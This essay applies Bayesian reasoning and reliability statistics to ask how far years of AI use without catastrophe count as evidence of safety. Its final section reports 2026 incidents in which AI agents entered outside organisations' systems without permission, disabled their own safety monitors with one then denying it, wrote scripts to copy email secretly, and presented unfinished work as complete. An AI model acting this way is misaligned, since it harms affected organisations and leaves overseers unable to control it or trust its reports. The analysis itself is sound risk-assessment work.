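# Whether a clean record of AI deployment counts as Bayesian evidence of safety

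## What is claimed, and the probability needed to test it

General-purpose AI systems came into wide public use in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, companies have put newer systems into search engines, offices and programming tools, and have begun to let them act on their own as "agents" that run commands and use websites. Over the same period, many researchers, including some who build these systems, have warned that AI could kill people on an enormous scale or escape human control. Neither has happened so far. Some people find this reassuring because the systems are so widely used. Others reply that such a disaster need happen only once, and that its absence so far proves nothing. They disagree about evidence, and the standard tool for such questions is Bayes' theorem, a result in probability theory that specifies how an observation should change a belief.

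The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" goes back at least to geologists of the 1890s. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes two famous later uses. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded that there was no intelligent life on other planets because no sign of it had been found. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that UN inspectors had failed to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky titled a 2007 essay with the opposite claim, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. As a statement about probability, Yudkowsky's version is right under conditions that ordinary cases usually meet. The older saying is still useful as a warning about cases where those conditions fail, or hold so weakly that the absence is only slight evidence.

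### What has and has not happened

A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of mass death or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. An *incident* is an observed harmful or unauthorised act by an AI system that falls short of catastrophe. A *clean record* is a period of deployment in which nobody has observed a catastrophe.

A clean record in this sense can include many incidents, and the actual record includes serious ones. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by AI agents at outside organisations. But as of October 2026, after nearly four years of wide use, no AI system is known to have caused mass death, and nobody has observed an irreversible loss of control. A loss of control is more likely than mass death to go unnoticed for some time.

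"Safe" also needs a precise definition, because no probabilities follow from a vague hypothesis. Let H be the hypothesis that current AI systems are *dangerous*, meaning that, as people now use them, they have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. Its negation, ¬H, is that this chance is negligible. This two-way split is crude because it omits the values between substantial and negligible, but it is enough to determine whether a clean record is evidence for or against H.

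### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Write P(H) for the probability that someone gives to H before making an observation O. This is the *prior*. The probability of H once O is taken into account is the *posterior*, written P(H | O) and read "the probability of H given O". By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | O) equals P(H and O) divided by P(O). And P(H and O) equals P(O | H) × P(H). Hence

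P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O).

The same equation holds with ¬H in place of H. Dividing one by the other makes P(O) cancel, and leaves

P(H | O) / P(¬H | O) = [P(O | H) / P(O | ¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)].

Posterior odds equal the *likelihood ratio* times prior odds. Odds are another way of writing a probability; a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

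In *Absence of Evidence*, the statistician Allen Downey defines an observation as evidence for whichever hypothesis makes it more likely. Applying this to unicorns, he estimates a 99% chance that somebody would have found them if they existed, because people have explored most of the world's land. The probability of not having found them is then 1% if they exist and 100% if they do not, a ratio of 100 to 1 against their existence.

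A search for lost keys is a more useful example because it is less thorough. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) describes someone who thinks the keys may be on the bookshelf, looks, sees only books, and concludes that they are not there. In a similar case, the keys have a 50% probability of being in this room, and a search of the room would find them 80% of the time if they were there. The search finds nothing, which has a probability of 20% if the keys are in the room and 100% if they are elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 5. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become posterior odds of 1 to 5, and the probability that the keys are in the room falls from 50% to about 17%.

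Someone who was 90% sure the keys were in the room started with odds of 9 to 1. The same failed search lowers the odds to 9 to 5, a probability of 64%. This person should still think the keys are probably in the room and has good reason to search it again. The failed search was good evidence that the keys were elsewhere, but it wasn't enough to outweigh the strong prior.

| Chance that the search finds keys that are there | Likelihood ratio when it finds nothing | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 90% |
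| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (nobody looks) | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (a glance from the door) | 0.95 | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.3% |

### Why finding nothing must count, if finding something would

The keys are one case of a general rule, and the proof is short. Let E be some event that may or may not occur, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Either E occurs or it does not, so

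P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E).

The two weights, P(E) and P(¬E), are positive and add up to 1, so the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors and must lie between them. Yudkowsky concludes from this in his essay that if seeing E would raise the probability of H above the prior, then failing to see E must lower it below the prior.

For AI, let H be the hypothesis that the systems in use are dangerous, and let E be a catastrophe during the period of deployment. A catastrophe is by definition more probable if H is true than if it is false, so seeing one would raise the probability of H, and a period without one lowers it. The clean record is therefore some evidence that the systems are not dangerous in this sense, for anyone who was not already certain whether they are.

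The same equation has another reading. Its right-hand side is the posterior that a person should expect on average, before knowing how things will turn out, and it equals the prior. Yudkowsky, in a companion essay, named this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*; statisticians had known it for decades under other names. A rearrangement shows how the two possible updates trade off:

P(E) × [P(H | E) − P(H)] = P(¬E) × [P(H) − P(H | ¬E)].

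A probable observation can move belief only a little, and an improbable one has to be able to move it a lot.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case much like a safety record. An analyst watches a process that succeeds or fails on each trial. On one account, success and failure are equally likely. On the other, the success rate is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The analyst starts by giving each account a probability of 50%, and after five successes in a row the probability of the second account rises to 84%. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 80%, would raise that figure by about 6 points, and a failure, which has a probability of about 20%, would lower it by about 24 points. Eighty per cent of 6 equals twenty per cent of 24, so the expected change is zero, and it would still be zero over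 the next hundred billion trials.

An example with made-up numbers for AI is more lopsided. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the systems are dangerous, and that dangerous systems would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the period while safe ones would have none. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 2%. A clean period would lower the probability that the systems are dangerous from 20% to about 18.4%, whereas a catastrophe would raise it to 100%. The reassurance from a clean period is real but has to be small, because this person already thought there was a 98% chance of one.

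A company that plans to run its system for another year to show that it is safe therefore cannot expect, on average, to be more confident of that at the end of the year than it is now. If it already knows that the year will show the system is safe, it should hold the higher confidence today. The year can test the claim of safety, but the test may go badly.

The rule also constrains people who are worried about AI. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches take care to appear virtuous. Earl Warren, then a California official, reasoned similarly in 1942 when he called the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans an ominous sign. Someone who counts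 every AI incident as a sign of danger, and every quiet month as a sign that the systems are biding their time, makes the same mistake, because if a quiet month raises the probability of danger, a month with an incident has to lower it.

### How much it counts, and what happens when nobody looks

This establishes the direction of the update but not its size. Stephens, who gives much the same proof, states explicitly that it does not show how much belief should change, and that a hypothesis that has lost some probability may still be the one to believe given the rest of the evidence. The size depends on the likelihood ratio, which depends on how probable it was that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Yudkowsky's example of a weak case is a gap in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence against a species having existed.

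The best defence of the motto comes from medicine. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. Its designers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference even if the difference that the doctors cared about was real. It found none, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

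We can apply the odds form of Bayes' rule to that trial. At the usual 5% threshold, a trial of two treatments that really are equal will find no significant difference about 95% of the time. This trial would also have found none 95% of the time if the difference existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the non-significant result alone should not have changed anyone's mind about whether the treatments differed. If the trial had been large enough to detect the difference 90% of the time, a non-significant result would have given a ratio of 0.10 to 0.95, or roughly 1 to 9.5. Altman and Bland do not really disagree with Yudkowsky, because they were describing searches that had almost no chance of finding anything.

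At the far end of that scale, nobody has searched at all. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" can mean that explorers looked and did not find it, or that nobody looked. Stephens puts the point formally with an example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If he never goes outside, the probability that he sees tracks is about zero whether or not a bear has come by, so seeing none is no evidence. If he goes outside but a friend sharing the cabin covers up every track, the ratio is again 1. Similarly, if nobody has checked a drug for side effects, the lack of known side effects does not justify even slight confidence that it has none.

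A commenter on the Bigfoot post observed that people sometimes see things they are not looking for, so even "nobody looked and nobody found" can be some evidence of absence. For mass death caused by AI, it would be nearly as strong as evidence from a search, because people would notice the deaths without searching, even if tracing them to an AI system took longer. Smaller harms, or a loss of control in its early stages, could go unnoticed unless someone looked for them.

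For mass death, deployment plays the part of the search. The test depends on the probability that dangerous systems, used as widely and for as long as these have been, would have caused a catastrophe by now. If it is 80%, the clean record is as informative as the search of the room, and the odds of danger should fall by a factor of five. If it is 5%, because the systems have been too weak to do such damage or because the kind of failure people fear takes longer to arrive, the record is only as informative as a glance from the door. People who find the clean record reassuring and people who dismiss it can both accept the algebra above. They disagree about this probability, which can't be derived from the theorem.

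### Belief and decision

Even if everyone agreed on the number and arrived at the same posterior, they could still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks there is a 17% chance that the keys are in the room may search it again or call a locksmith, depending on how long another search would take and what the locksmith charges. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash on each flight would ground an airline, but the same chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella.

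Altman and Bland raise the same point about public health. Doctors can reasonably decline a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but this does not justify officials in waiting for positive evidence of harm before acting against a possible hazard. Their examples in 1995 included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of "mad cow disease" from cattle. They add that the importance of looking for evidence depends on how serious the effect would be and how many people are exposed.

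How far a clean record should change the probability of danger is a separate question from what to do at the resulting probability, and confusing the two leads to errors on both sides. Four years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but a person convinced that AI calls for great caution may feel bound to deny it. The case for caution does not require that denial. The essayist and risk theorist Nassim Taleb, for example, bases his case on the size and permanence of the possible loss. Someone else may correctly show that the record has lowered the probability of danger from, say, 5% to 4%, and treat that as enough reason to carry on. Whether 4% is low enough depends on the possible losses and gains, which are not part of Bayes' theorem.

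## How much a run without failures lowers a constant risk

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety the more likely dangerous systems were to have caused a catastrophe by now. That probability is easiest to calculate if the risk is the same in every trial, the trials are independent, and someone notices every failure. A trial can be a year of use, a flight, a mile of driving or a single task. None of these assumptions quite holds for AI, since developers keep replacing their models, one flaw can cause many failures together, some harm goes unnoticed, and the risk may grow as systems become more capable. These differences mostly make a clean record weaker evidence, so the simple calculation gives roughly the strongest evidence that a record of a given length can provide.

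### Four clean years

Suppose each trial has a probability p of ending in failure. When the trial is a unit of exposure such as a year, p is the *hazard rate*. A single trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If there is no risk at all, n clean trials are certain. The likelihood ratio of "no risk" against "risk p" is therefore

1 / (1 − p)^n.

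The table applies this to four clean years. Each row assumes that AI systems carry either no risk of catastrophe or the yearly risk in the first column, and starts with even odds between the two.

| Yearly risk if the systems are dangerous | Chance of four clean years at that risk | Likelihood ratio for "no risk" | Chance of catastrophe in a year, before the record | Chance of catastrophe next year, after it |
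| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6.3% | 16 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 1.52 | 5% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 1.04 | 0.5% | 0.49% |

In the middle row, "no risk" and "10% a year" each start with a probability of 50%, so the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is half of 10%, or 5%. Four years of worldwide use without a catastrophe multiply the odds in favour of "no risk" by 1.52, which lowers the probability of "10% a year" from 50% to 39.6%. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 10% of 39.6%, or about 4%, down from 5%.

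For small p, the likelihood ratio is close to e^(np), where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of failures in n trials at that risk. At a risk of 10% a year, only 0.4 catastrophes are expected in four years, so seeing none is not very surprising. A likelihood ratio of 20 requires about three expected failures. Reaching that ratio takes 5 clean years against a yearly risk of 50%, 29 against a risk of 10%, and 299 against a risk of 1%.

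The record is therefore strong evidence against a 2022 estimate that the yearly risk was one in two, but hardly any evidence against an estimate of one in a hundred. A yearly risk of one in a hundred is still very large for a catastrophe, because it means about a 40% chance of at least one in fifty years.

### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

These comparisons need a rival hypothesis with a definite p. The *rule of three* does without one. To derive it, find the risk at which n clean trials would have had only a 5% chance of happening, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

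p ≈ 3/n.

A doctor who has given a drug to 300 patients without one serious reaction can put an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the risk, with 95% confidence. This calculation uses no prior, but it assumes that the risk is constant, that patients' outcomes are independent and that every serious reaction is detected. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that if the true risk were above the limit, there would have been at most a 5% chance of a run this long without a serious reaction. It does not mean that the risk has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability depends on what one believed beforehand.

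For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a program that has handled 4,602 test cases without failure, which supports 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. They add that the testers must recognise every failure and that each kind of case must come up as often in the test as in real use.

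The 3/n approximation, which would give 75% here, is inaccurate for as few as four trials. Solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 exactly gives p ≈ 53%, so four clean years alone exclude only yearly risks above 53% at 95% confidence.

Although people have given AI systems an enormous number of tasks, counting tasks instead of years adds no evidence, because it only divides the same exposure into smaller units. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems do one billion tasks a year. Four billion tasks without a catastrophe put an upper limit of 3 in 4 billion on the risk per task. At that limit, another billion tasks would bring 0.75 expected catastrophes and a 53% chance of at least one, the same as when the record is counted as four years.

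*Laplace's rule of succession*, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, does use a prior. It treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. After n clean trials, the probability that the next one fails is the average of p, weighted by how well each value predicted the clean run:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After four clean years this gives 1 in 6, or about 17%, for the fifth. The even-odds calculation gave 4% from the same record. The whole difference lies in the priors, since Laplace's puts the chance of a catastrophe in the very first year at one half.

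Laplace's rule also depends on the choice of unit. With months as trials, 48 clean months give a risk of 1 in 50 for the next month and about 20% for the next twelve months. This is higher than the 17% from yearly trials because the monthly prior is more pessimistic. It puts the chance of a catastrophe at one half for the first month and 12 in 13 for the first year. Hardly anyone thought the risk was that high when ChatGPT came out. Laplace's rule is suitable when all we know about a process is that it can succeed or fail, and for AI it is useful mainly as a pessimistic reference point.

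### Miles without a death

The same problem arises with self-driving cars. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles.

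Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with prior beliefs included. They supposed that the makers aimed to build a car a hundred times safer than the average driver, and that an assessor was 90% confident, before any road testing, that they had succeeded. This assessor would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as the average driver.

Fewer miles are needed because most of the final confidence comes from the prior. A 90% prior is odds of 9 to 1, and a 95% posterior is odds of 19 to 1, so the miles only have to supply a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. Zhao and colleagues took the most pessimistic version of the assessor's prior, in which the good car is exactly a hundred times safer than the average driver and the bad car is only just worse than average. The good car almost certainly covers 69 million miles without a death,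 and the bad car has a slightly less than even chance of doing so. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.1, as required.

An assessor with only 10% confidence that the makers had met their goal starts from odds of 1 to 9. The road miles must then multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure. Zhao and colleagues note that Laplace's assumption that every rate is equally likely gives a figure that differs from RAND's by a single mile.

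| What the assessor brings to the test | Miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| No prior (the RAND calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer | 476 million |

So after the same 100 million clean miles, one person can justifiably declare the car safe enough while another asks for several times as many. They disagree about the design, the simulations and the checks that came before the road test. Likewise, someone with good independent grounds for thinking AI systems safe needs only a modest clean record to become confident, while someone without such grounds needs a very long one.

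### Where a short record is strong

A clean run is powerful evidence when the bad hypothesis predicts frequent failures. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to specialists in reliable computing, gives an example with invented figures for new types of airliner. Suppose that 90% of newly certified types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, as their certificates claim, and that the other 10% turn out much worse, with an accident once in 100 flights. A passenger on the first flight of a new type does not know which kind it is, and accepts a risk of

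0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the certificate is wrong, so lowering the claimed risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion would barely change the passenger's actual risk.

Suppose the new type now completes 1,000 flights without an accident. A bad type would do this with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, while a good type almost certainly would. The probability that the new type is bad therefore drops from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. The risk on the next flight drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 10 million, which is close to the figure on the certificate. Strigini concludes more generally that a type's operation without surprises, under strict monitoring, is rightly reassuring.

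Those thousand flights are decisive because we would expect a bad type to crash ten times in that many. If bad types instead crash once in 10,000 flights, the expected number of crashes is only 0.1. The probability of a bad type then falls only from 10% to 9.1%, and the risk on the next flight falls from about 10 in a million to about 9 in a million. A passenger who doesn't know how often a bad type would crash can't tell which calculation to use.

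Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) address that difficulty in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Someone who has no idea how wrong a safety claim could be may not trust any upper limit on the failure rate short of certain failure. In the airliner example, that would put the first-flight risk at 10%. But a single safe flight rules out certain failure, and a hundred safe flights make a failure rate of 1 in 10 very hard to believe. The worst failure rate that is still plausible therefore falls as safe flights accumulate.

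The first few trials without failure can lower the estimated risk substantially. In an example from the earlier paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 2,000 uses, and has no opinion about how often it might fail otherwise. Before any use, the highest risk of failure on the next use that is consistent with this belief is about 1 in 95. After 50 clean uses, it is about 1 in 1,750. Further clean uses lower it more slowly, and never below 1 in 2,000, because the expert's belief doesn't specify how far below that the failure rate might be.

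### Assuming the worst about what remains

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify those probabilities. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the result can depend on them. Under Laplace's prior, a program with 4,602 clean uses has a 99% chance of getting through the next 46. They then kept only the total probability that this prior puts on rates below one in a million, on rates between one in a million and one in 10,000, and on higher rates. In the worst case consistent with those three totals, the program needs 46,861 clean uses for the same conclusion, about ten times as many. The difference of some 42,000 uses comes from the smooth shape of Laplace's prior, which nobody had any evidence for.

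*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids such hidden help. The assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend, and reports the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that part and the data. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies a simple version to fleets of self-driving vehicles, to find the probability that a fleet will have no "mishap" in a stated amount of future operation.

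The assessor starts with P, the prior probability that the system's risk is exactly zero. Worn tyres and reckless drivers in other cars are excluded, so the risk covers only mishaps caused by design faults. A system with no dangerous design fault will never cause a mishap of this kind, however long it runs. The probability that the system has such a fault and will eventually fail is 1 − P. The assessor does not estimate how often it would fail.

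Next, suppose that all of this remainder sits on a single failure rate q. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are clean too is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The probability of a clean future given a clean past is the prior probability of both divided by the prior probability of a clean past. This is Bayes' theorem applied to two hypotheses, that the risk is zero and that it is q.

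The last step is to find the q that gives the lowest result. Trying one rate at a time is enough, because spreading the remainder over several rates gives a weighted average of the single-rate results, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The minimum depends only on P and the ratio of m to n, so it is the same for 10 past flights and 50 future ones as for 10 million and 50 million.

In the main example from Bishop and colleagues, P is 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past one. In the worst case, the probability of no mishap is 94%. The table shows how that minimum arises, with q expressed as the expected number of failures in the past period.

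| Failures to expect in the past at rate q | Chance that a faulty system had a clean past | Probability that the system is faulty, given the clean past | Chance of a mishap in a future five times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.37 | 69% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A clean past largely rules out a high failure rate, because a system with such a rate would probably have failed already. A very low rate remains plausible, but a system with that rate will probably get through the future period without failing too. The worst case lies between them, at a rate low enough for the system to have plausibly avoided failure so far but high enough to pose a substantial risk later. At a rate that gives 0.37 expected failures over the past period, a faulty system had a 69% chance of a clean record. Over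 a future period five times as long, it would have 1.85 expected failures and only a 16% chance of a clean run.

That worst rate is about one accident in 2,700 flights for a type with 1,000 clean flights, and about one in 27,000 for a type with 10,000. For four clean years it is a yearly risk of about 9%, and the earlier table showed that four clean years do little to exclude a risk of that size.

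Without any record, the worst case is that a faulty system fails at once, so confidence is just P, or 90%. The clean record raises it to 94%. Confidence never falls below P, however long the future period. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, emphasize this floor when explaining how aviation authorities can approve software for the whole life of an aircraft type. Over a very long future, a faulty system will fail anyway, so only the chance that the system had no fault to begin with protects the public.

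The result depends heavily on P, which the clean record does not provide. Bishop and colleagues accept that a substantial probability of zero risk is plausible only for very simple systems, such as an emergency brake that checks for fixed obstacles. They do not claim it for the driving software, which is complex and relies on machine learning. For such software, they suggest replacing zero with a failure rate so low that it would add no noticeable risk over the period in question. This works for short periods, but over longer ones the risk adds up, and developers need further evidence, from simulation or formal checks, to argue that the rate is even lower.

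A large AI model is even less like a simple emergency brake. But the event at issue is much more extreme than a road accident, and a system full of faults may still be unable to cause it. On those grounds, someone could think it very probable that current systems pose practically no risk of catastrophe. They would have to defend that view by pointing to what the systems can and cannot do, because four years without a catastrophe would also have been likely if the yearly risk were several per cent.

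### How far ahead a clean past reaches

One can also start from a desired confidence, such as 95%, and calculate how much future operation the clean record supports. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the *confidence horizon* and express it as a multiple, k, of past operation. For a prior of 0.9, they give a horizon of about five times past operation, treating 94% as close enough to 95%. Their more exact figures give a 95% horizon of about three times past operation for a prior of 0.9, and five times for a prior of 0.92.

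The prior can be much lower when the horizon is short. A prior of 0.5 is enough for 95% confidence over a future one fifth as long as the past, and 0.07 is enough for a future one twenty-fifth as long. For a future a hundred times as long as the past, the prior must already be about 0.95, so the clean record contributes practically nothing.

This is the reasoning behind *staged expansion*, in which a developer starts small and uses each clean period to justify a somewhat larger deployment. Rushby and colleagues think it explains how new airliners enter service. All the aircraft of one type may together make between 100 million and a billion flights in their lifetime, but they are certified after perhaps a thousand test flights. That is too few to support a claim about the whole lifetime, but it can support confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months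 are clean, they support confidence in the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

Bishop and colleagues work out such a schedule for test cars. They assume 80% prior confidence that the accident rate is negligible for the purpose and require 90% confidence of no mishap, which gives k = 3. One car drives for a month without a mishap, which justifies three cars for the second month. After two clean months the total is four car-months, enough to justify nine cars in the third. After a third clean month the total is 13 car-months and the horizon is 39, which nine cars will use up in a little over four months.

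As the last step shows, a horizon measured in operating time can mislead because it covers less calendar time as the fleet grows. A horizon of 39 car-months is more than three years for one car and about four months for nine.

Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, so that the number in use grows in proportion to time and the total distance driven grows with the square of time. If k is 5, the horizon ends when the total distance reaches six times its present value. A constant fleet takes five more years to reach that total for each year of record. The growing fleet reaches it when the time since the start has multiplied by √6, or about 2.45, so after one clean year the horizon is about 1.45 years. The rate of production does not affect this result, provided that it stays constant.

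A sudden expansion has a sharper effect. In another example from the same paper, a company runs five specialised vehicles in a protected environment for two years, then starts adding ten more every month. If it had kept to five vehicles, its clean record would have covered the next ten years. Once the expansion starts, the same record covers about ten months. If the company instead added three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon would never fall below about 15 months. In both cases, the horizon lengthens again as the larger fleet builds up its own clean record.

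If total past use doubles every year, it reaches six times its present size in about 2.6 years (log₂ 6), however many clean years have already passed. With a constant fleet or steady production, this horizon gets longer with every clean year.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI use has doubled every year and that every use carries the same small risk of catastrophe. If use in the first year was 1 unit, the four years so far total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units. The fifth year alone will add 16, more than the four previous years combined. The table combines this growth pattern with the priors that Bishop and colleagues calculated.

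| Prior probability of zero risk | Horizon as a multiple of past use, at 95% confidence | Horizon after four clean years if use stays constant | Horizon if use doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | 5 | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.90 | 3 | 12 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.82 | 1 | 4 years | 11 months |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 2 years | 7 months |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 10 months | 3 months |
| 0.07 | 0.04 | 2 months | 3 weeks |

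For someone with a 50% prior probability that the risk is zero, the four clean years imply at least a 94% probability of getting through the fifth without a catastrophe if use stays constant. If use doubles, that lower bound falls to 82%, even with the same record and prior.

How much growth matters depends on the source of the risk. If each task carries a small chance of catastrophe, then doubling the number of tasks roughly doubles the yearly risk, and the right-hand column applies. But a catastrophe might depend mainly on a few events each year, such as the release of a new frontier model, and hardly at all on how many people use it. The right measure of exposure is then the number of those events. A billion more conversations would add little risk, but the safety record would also be much smaller, consisting of a few dozen releases at most instead of billions of conversations.

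## Harm that goes unseen, and lesser incidents as evidence

The calculations so far have assumed that someone notices every failure. That is a fair assumption for plane crashes, but an AI agent can read a company's files without anyone there finding out. To allow for this, let d be the probability that people detect an event and report it in time for it to count in the record. If the yearly risk is p, the chance that a given year spoils the record is pd instead of p. The likelihood ratio for "no risk" after n clean years, which was 1/(1 − p)^n, becomes

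1 / (1 − pd)^n.

With a yearly risk of 10% and d = 0.5, four clean years give a ratio of 1/0.95^4, or about 1.23, compared with 1.52 if someone notices every harm. The table again starts with even odds between "no risk" and "10% a year".

| d | Likelihood ratio for "no risk" after four clean years | Probability of "10% a year" after them | Chance that an event has already happened unnoticed, if the risk is 10% a year |
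| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.52 | 39.6% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.46 | 40.7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 44.9% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 49.0% | 32% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 34% |

Poor detection makes the record weaker evidence about the future. It also means that the record may be wrong about the past, as the last column shows.

The rule of three changes in the same way, with its upper limit rising from 3/n to 3/(nd). If d = 0.5, four clean years no longer exclude any yearly risk, however high, at 95% confidence. Even if an event happened every year, there would be a 0.5^4, or about 6%, chance that all four went unreported.

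Detection and reporting can fail separately. If people notice 80% of some kind of event and report 60% of what they notice, then d, the chance that an event is both noticed and reported, is 0.48. The formula should use the value d would have if the systems were dangerous. A dangerous system might be better at hiding what it does, so an estimate of d based on harmless mistakes could be too high.

Two independent searches make it possible to estimate d. Suppose a developer searches its logs and finds 100 organisations that its agents entered, 5 of which had already noticed. The victims' detection rate is then about 5%, provided the log search was no more likely to find the cases victims had noticed than those they had missed.

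### Which harms come to light

For mass death, d is close to 1, but for intrusions into computer systems it can be very low. As Aryan reported in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, announced on 15 October 2026 that AI agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during "research and evaluation activity". The agents had read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations had detected this, and CERT-In learned of it because the AI companies came forward. If detection had depended on the victims, d would have been zero in these cases. CERT-In did not publish the number of organisations, so outsiders cannot calculate a general rate from these cases.

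Slow damage is also hard to see, because no day looks much worse than the one before. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how control over an AI system can weaken gradually as its performance drifts and the people monitoring it pay less attention. In such cases, d starts low and rises over time, so a short record is especially uninformative.

Detection can depend heavily on what people ask. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes models that skip parts of long tasks, present the work as finished, and sometimes cheat without making it clear. AI reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating unless their instructions specified what kind of cheating to look for. When the writer asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. This evidence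 comes mainly from one person's experience with two Claude models on unusually hard tasks, and the writer does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work.

A system can also itself lower d. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 3 and 6 October 2026, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and that one of them then denied it.

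### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other people's systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists cases at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, all during research or security tests. In the most serious case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent accessed files on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer. Where the exact date of discovery isn't public, the table gives the latest date by which someone must have known.

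| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini models enter outside systems | May | by September | September |
| An OpenAI agent reads non-public files on the Medicare portal | June | by September | September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | by 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
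| OpenAI's agents disable or weaken monitoring | 3 and 6 October | by 20 October | 20 October |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly, but never runs them | some weeks before 18 November | by 18 November | 18 November |

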